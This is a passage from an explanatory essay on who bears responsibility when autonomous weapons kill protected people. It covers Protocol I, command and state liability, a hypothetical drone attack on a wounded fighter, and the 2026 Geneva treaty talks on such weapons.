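The proto-conscience could also widen the gap by giving people something to blame. A ministry could tell reporters that "the conscience module failed", which sounds like an explanation but names no one. The blame could also fall on a human operator. M. C. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An operator whose warnings are mostly false will probably dismiss a true one eventually. The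 record will include the ignored warning, but may omit that the people who designed the job made this almost inevitable.

### The Partnership Principle and "robot responsibility"

Hutler and colleagues consider what people are responsible for before any harm happens. Under their Partnership Principle, anyone who gives an autonomous robot a task, not only a doctor, must know or reasonably believe that the robot won't violate that person's own moral, ethical or legal obligations in carrying it out. For example, the owner of a self-driving car that runs over someone's foot can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the car follows different ethical rules. Hutler and colleagues make an exception for very slight harms, and don't claim that the principle applies everywhere.

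They give a practical and a moral reason for it. The practical reason is that partners who follow different rules get in each other's way. In an example adapted from Kant, a servant who always tells the truth and a homeowner who expects the servant to lie could fail to escape a murderer at the door, although both want the homeowner to live. The moral reason is that people should not get a subordinate to do what they are not permitted to do themselves.

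Applied to weapons, the principle makes the commander responsible for a decision the commander controls. An investigator can ask what evidence the commander had that the drone would spare the wounded, rather than whether the commander could have foreseen one particular death, and can fault a commander who never read the test report.

But the principle may be too strict if taken literally. With a miss rate of 1 in 100 and 500 wounded men, no commander could reasonably believe that the drones would never attack a protected person. Commanders can't be certain that their soldiers never will either, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner can be put on trial. A weaker version would require commanders to reasonably believe that the weapon would fail no more often than a careful soldier. This again raises Simpson and Müller's question about how much risk is tolerable, and it doesn't settle who is responsible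 when a commander's belief was reasonable and someone dies anyway.

"Robot responsibility", their term for the range of harms that a robot should avoid causing, doesn't fill this gap because it has no connection to the blame, anger, apology or repair that give responsibility its point between people. They suggest taking guidance from personal injury law, which limits responsibility to reasonably foreseeable harms. A weapon's robot responsibilities could include checking whether a person on the ground is wounded. That would be useful in a contract, because a manufacturer whose product didn't perform the check would have broken a promise. But a ministry that described the drone as "responsible for recognizing the wounded" could easily mislead the public about who has to answer for what happens to them.

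Hutler and colleagues want robots to give explanations, partly to assure people that a harm was an accident and not part of the design. For a weapon, such an explanation could reassure people too easily, because a strike can be unintended and still result from a design that someone should have rejected.

### Crimes, commanders and states

The law treats individuals and states differently. Under Article 85 of Protocol I, a person commits a grave breach, which is a war crime, if he willfully attacks someone he knows is hors de combat and causes death or serious injury. This is hard to prove against someone who launched a drone an hour earlier and never saw the victim. Lawyers disagree about how far recklessness can replace knowledge and intent in such crimes.

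*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable for some crimes of their subordinates. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because a drone has no criminal intent and so can't commit the underlying crime. A prosecutor would usually have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal, or that some other human in the chain committed a crime.

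States are easier to hold responsible than individuals, at least on paper. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A 2022 report by the UN expert group, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes, confirms that a state is internationally responsible for every wrongful act involving these weapons. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

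Leveringhaus argues that "the buck stops" with the state. He cites the case of Robert Bales, a US soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States compensated the victims' families even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command. The case shows that a state can pay for harm it didn't order, but it is weaker evidence that states accept responsibility, since governments often make such payments without admitting that they owed them.

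A state could still argue that it broke no rule, because it took every feasible precaution and the drone made an unavoidable error. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault, as companies in many countries do for harm from unusually dangerous activities. This would compensate victims and give armies a financial reason to buy better detectors, though it wouldn't identify a person who deserves blame.

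### A wounded fighter in a shell hole

In a hypothetical case, a fighter lies in a shell hole with a shattered thigh. He has lost his rifle and can't fight, so the law protects him. An attack drone without a radio link flies over. In dry-weather tests, its detector missed 2 percent of wounded people. Nobody tested it in rain. The software estimates the probability that each person is hors de combat and holds fire if that probability is above a limit the commander set before launch.

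In one version of the case, the detector reports a 30 percent probability. The commander had raised the limit from 5 to 40 percent, so the drone attacks and kills the man. In another, it is raining, the detector reports 1 percent, and the drone attacks. In the last, the weather is dry, but the detector still reports 1 percent.

| | Flagged at 30 percent | Missed in the rain | Missed in dry weather |
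|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To blame if the software hid what the limit meant | To blame for concealing that rain might affect the detector | Not to blame if the work was careful |
| Tester | To blame if nobody checked how the limit affected firing | To blame if the report implied that it covered all weather | Not to blame if the 2 percent figure was honest |
| Commander | Mainly to blame, for raising the limit | Mainly to blame if the report gave a clear warning | Answerable for the mission, but perhaps not to blame |
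| State | Responsible, and owes compensation | Responsible if it could have recognized the wound | Should pay, but may deny that it broke the law |

When the system flags the wound, the commander's moral responsibility is fairly clear from the log, because the commander chose to disregard a substantial chance that the drone's targets were protected. The criminal case is less clear because the commander never knew about this particular man. The commander could also point out that headquarters approved the setting, or that the screen labeled it "engagement confidence" and didn't mention wounded people. Each of these facts would shift some of the blame to someone else, but not all of it. The state would have difficulty denying a violation, since Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat and the state's own equipment had registered signs of the wound.

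If it was raining, the documents matter more than the log for deciding who is responsible. The commander had no good reason to rely on the tester's figures if the report stated that they applied only in dry weather. But if the report gave only a single figure of 98 percent, someone who knew better may have misled the commander.

The dry-weather case comes closest to a real responsibility gap. Everybody did their job, and the man died because he was among the 2 percent. Whoever approved that figure should have to defend it in public. The defense would fail if an operator with a radio link could have seen the wound, because the army could then have prevented the death by keeping a person involved. If no human could have seen it either, the case is like that of a careful soldier who shoots a wounded man at dusk. Most people would call that a tragedy and blame nobody, and it isn't obvious why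 they should judge the drone's mistake differently.

Networks of weapons would make all three versions harder to investigate. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, 2026) describes systems in which one device finds a possible target, another validates it and another attacks. Each device's role may change with the circumstances. A second drone might have filmed the man's wound from a better angle but not passed the image on. Testers can't examine every combination in advance, so somebody would have to be responsible for deciding which devices may work together.

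A weapon may also have several developers, including a company that supplied a general-purpose AI model and never saw the weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon resisted contract terms that would have added restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". A supplier that can't restrict how an army uses its model has less control over the result, but it can still decide whether to sell.

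### Principles and policies on human responsibility

Governments agree, at least in words, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This is one of eleven guiding principles that states in the UN expert group adopted in 2019. The principles don't specify which humans are responsible, or what these people must know and control.

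The expert group's draft of December 2025 was more specific. Under it, states must ensure individual accountability, operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and have effective ways to investigate possible violations. It also called for understandable interfaces and training in the weapon's limitations. It didn't mention keeping records of what a weapon detected, although investigators would often need them. Another provision would restrict these weapons to military objects. Armies that followed it wouldn't send an autonomous drone to hunt people in shell holes, and the wounded fighter would be at risk mainly near a vehicle or a gun.

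Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued in March that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control. This is largely premise 4 of the argument for a responsibility gap, restated as a demand. The claim is persuasive when applied to the commander, who can't fairly be blamed for a weapon nobody could limit or predict. It doesn't apply to compensation, which a state can pay even if nobody had much control.

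US policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, from 2012, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version, which Mako and Al-Thani described in May 2026, requires realistic testing and legal reviews, and leaves responsibility with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a system. The appropriate level of judgment varies. A system that defends a base against drones may need less human input during an attack than an attack drone over a city.

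Mako and Al-Thani report that in March 2026 the US delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues that the law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. A flexible standard makes blame harder to assign, though it has practical advantages. An investigator can establish whether a human approved a strike, but a careless commander has much more room to argue that a decision was "appropriate" or made in "good faith". Mako and Al-Thani warn that without stronger safeguards, the US standard could become a formality when operators are overwhelmed with targets.

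### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted a report with a set of elements for a possible agreement. Its definition of autonomous weapons stays close to earlier drafts but refers more loosely to weapons and technology "operating together". Sari calls the text a significant breakthrough but thinks the definition leaves important questions open. Read literally, it could cover sensors that are merely able to contribute to an attack, so states might have to review them as weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep a paragraph on human control and judgment. That paragraph called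 for oversight by a responsible chain of command so that a human can assess whether the weapon complies with the law.

Many governments wanted to turn these elements into a treaty. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows how the group of supporters grew. On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

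The two sides disagree partly about whether the law has a gap. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. According to ThePrint, the expert group's chair said that others want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, because the laws of war place duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Existing law does cover the commander who raises the limit to 40 percent and the state that sends the drone. But it doesn't specify how much testing a commander must have seen or what an army must record, and without such rules it will often be impossible to prove that anyone was at fault.

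Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested finishing a draft protocol by 2028. The conference ended on November 21. ABC News reported that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

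The legal news site Jurist reports that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The consensus rule will still let a single state block a binding protocol in 2028.
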